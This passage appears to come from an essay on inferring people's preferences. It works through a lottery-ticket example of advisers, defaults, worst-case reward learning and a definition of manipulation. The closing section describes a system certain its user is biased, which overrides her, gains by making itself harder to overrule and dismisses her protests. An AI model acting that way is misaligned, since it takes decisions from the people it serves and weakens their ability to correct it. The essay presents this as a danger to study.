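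Stopping the purchase makes sense only if an adviser is fairly confident that the woman's weighting is an error, but showing her the average payout is worthwhile even if he thinks the chance of error is one in ten. This gives both advisers a good reason to show her the payout first, even if they disagree about whether her weighting is an error.

Studies that Oprea cites suggest, though, that information may do less than the example assumes. If it prevented only 2% of errors instead of half, the policy would no longer be worth 10 cents of anyone's time. An adviser who wants a larger effect may prefer the default, which works even on people who ignore the numbers. But the default works partly because people don't get round to changing it, and some of those people wanted the ticket. If the woman has no settled preference, the default may also give her one, so her later contentment would be weak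 evidence that the adviser had chosen well.

The adviser can't learn from the price why she wants the ticket, but he can ask her. He still has to interpret an answer such as "I just feel lucky", which could express either a taste or a mistaken belief about her chances.

### Choosing for the worst case

An adviser may also feel unable to name any value of q. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule for software in this position. They start with the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence about a person. Most existing programs pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli would have the program consider how badly each action could turn out under any reward function in the set, and take the action whose worst result is least bad:

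best action = the x that minimises max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

Here L(r, x) is the loss from doing x if r is what the person wants. With two readings of the $8 ticket, buying loses at most $3 and declining loses at most $5.16, so the program buys. It would buy at any price up to about $9, as an adviser with q = 0.5 would. If the program may also act at random, it can limit the expected loss to $1.90 under either reading by buying 63% of the time, but few people would want an assistant that decides this way.

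The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how badly the evidence falls short for the task. At a price of $4, buying is best under both readings and the loss is zero, so the adviser needs no further evidence. At a price of $9, the loss is about $4, and he has good reason to ask a question first. Lazzati and Metelli accept that the loss will sometimes be too large to tolerate. The program then needs more evidence, or its users have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

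If the task is to state the ticket's value instead of buying it, the safest answer is the midpoint of $5 and $13.16, or about $9.08. This answer is off by at most $4.08, though it isn't the ticket's value under either reading. Lazzati and Metelli observe more generally that the safest reward function to report may lie outside the feasible set.

Worst-case choice removes the need for q, but someone still has to decide which readings belong in the set. One kind of evidence Lazzati and Metelli allow is a limit, t, on how far a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the programmer sets t at $2, the woman's $8 purchase rules out the reading that she wants only money, because on that reading the purchase is a $3 mistake. The program is left with the reading that she likes long shots. If he sets t at $4, both readings stay in the set.

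Unless the assumptions limit how badly people may plan, the set of readings also includes one on which she wants to lose money. Suppose someone offers her $5 for nothing. Accepting loses $5 on that reading and refusing loses $5 on the ordinary one, so the rule gives the program no reason to accept, which is a practical consequence of the impossibility theorem. A worst-case rule also gives far-fetched readings as much influence as plausible ones. If the set included a reading on which the ticket is worth $40 to her but she is too timid to pay that much, the program would buy it at any price up to $22.50.

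### A system that is sure its user is wrong

Software that acts for people can also influence which decisions they face. Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to define manipulating or overriding someone's preferences as pushing her towards situations in which she acts very badly by her own reward function. A shopping assistant that showed the ticket buyer only long shots would fit this definition if her weighting is an error, because she would overpay whenever she accepted an offer priced above its average payout. If the weighting is her preference, the same assistant would be finding her things she likes. An auditor would have to choose between these readings before deciding whether the assistant had manipulated her.

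The danger grows when the system is certain of its reading. Suppose it can stop the $8 purchase, buy the ticket for her, or show her the average payout and let her decide. As before, the information persuades her half of the time if her weighting is an error and never if it is a preference. Leaving aside the few seconds this takes, the expected results by the system's own calculation are:

| The system's q | Stop the purchase | Buy for her | Inform her and let her decide |
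|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | +$1.08 | +$1.83 |
| 0.9 | $0 | −$2.18 | −$0.83 |
| 1 | $0 | −$3.00 | −$1.50 |

At q = 0.5, the system does best by leaving the decision to her, because her answer is evidence of what she wants. Above about 0.77, it does better by stopping her. At q = 1, its expected loss is $1.50 each time it lets her decide, so it gains by overriding her and would also gain by making itself harder to overrule. Nothing she says can change this, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. If she protests that she understands the odds and enjoys the draw, the system will attribute the protest to the same bias.

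For the ticket, this deprives her of a small pleasure. The patient who would accept at most a 10% risk of death has much more to lose, because a system that took it as certain that her answer needs debiasing would favour the operation that kills one patient in five. Being able to refuse is her only protection if the correction is wrong, but if the correction is right, refusing means she misses a treatment that would have served her better.
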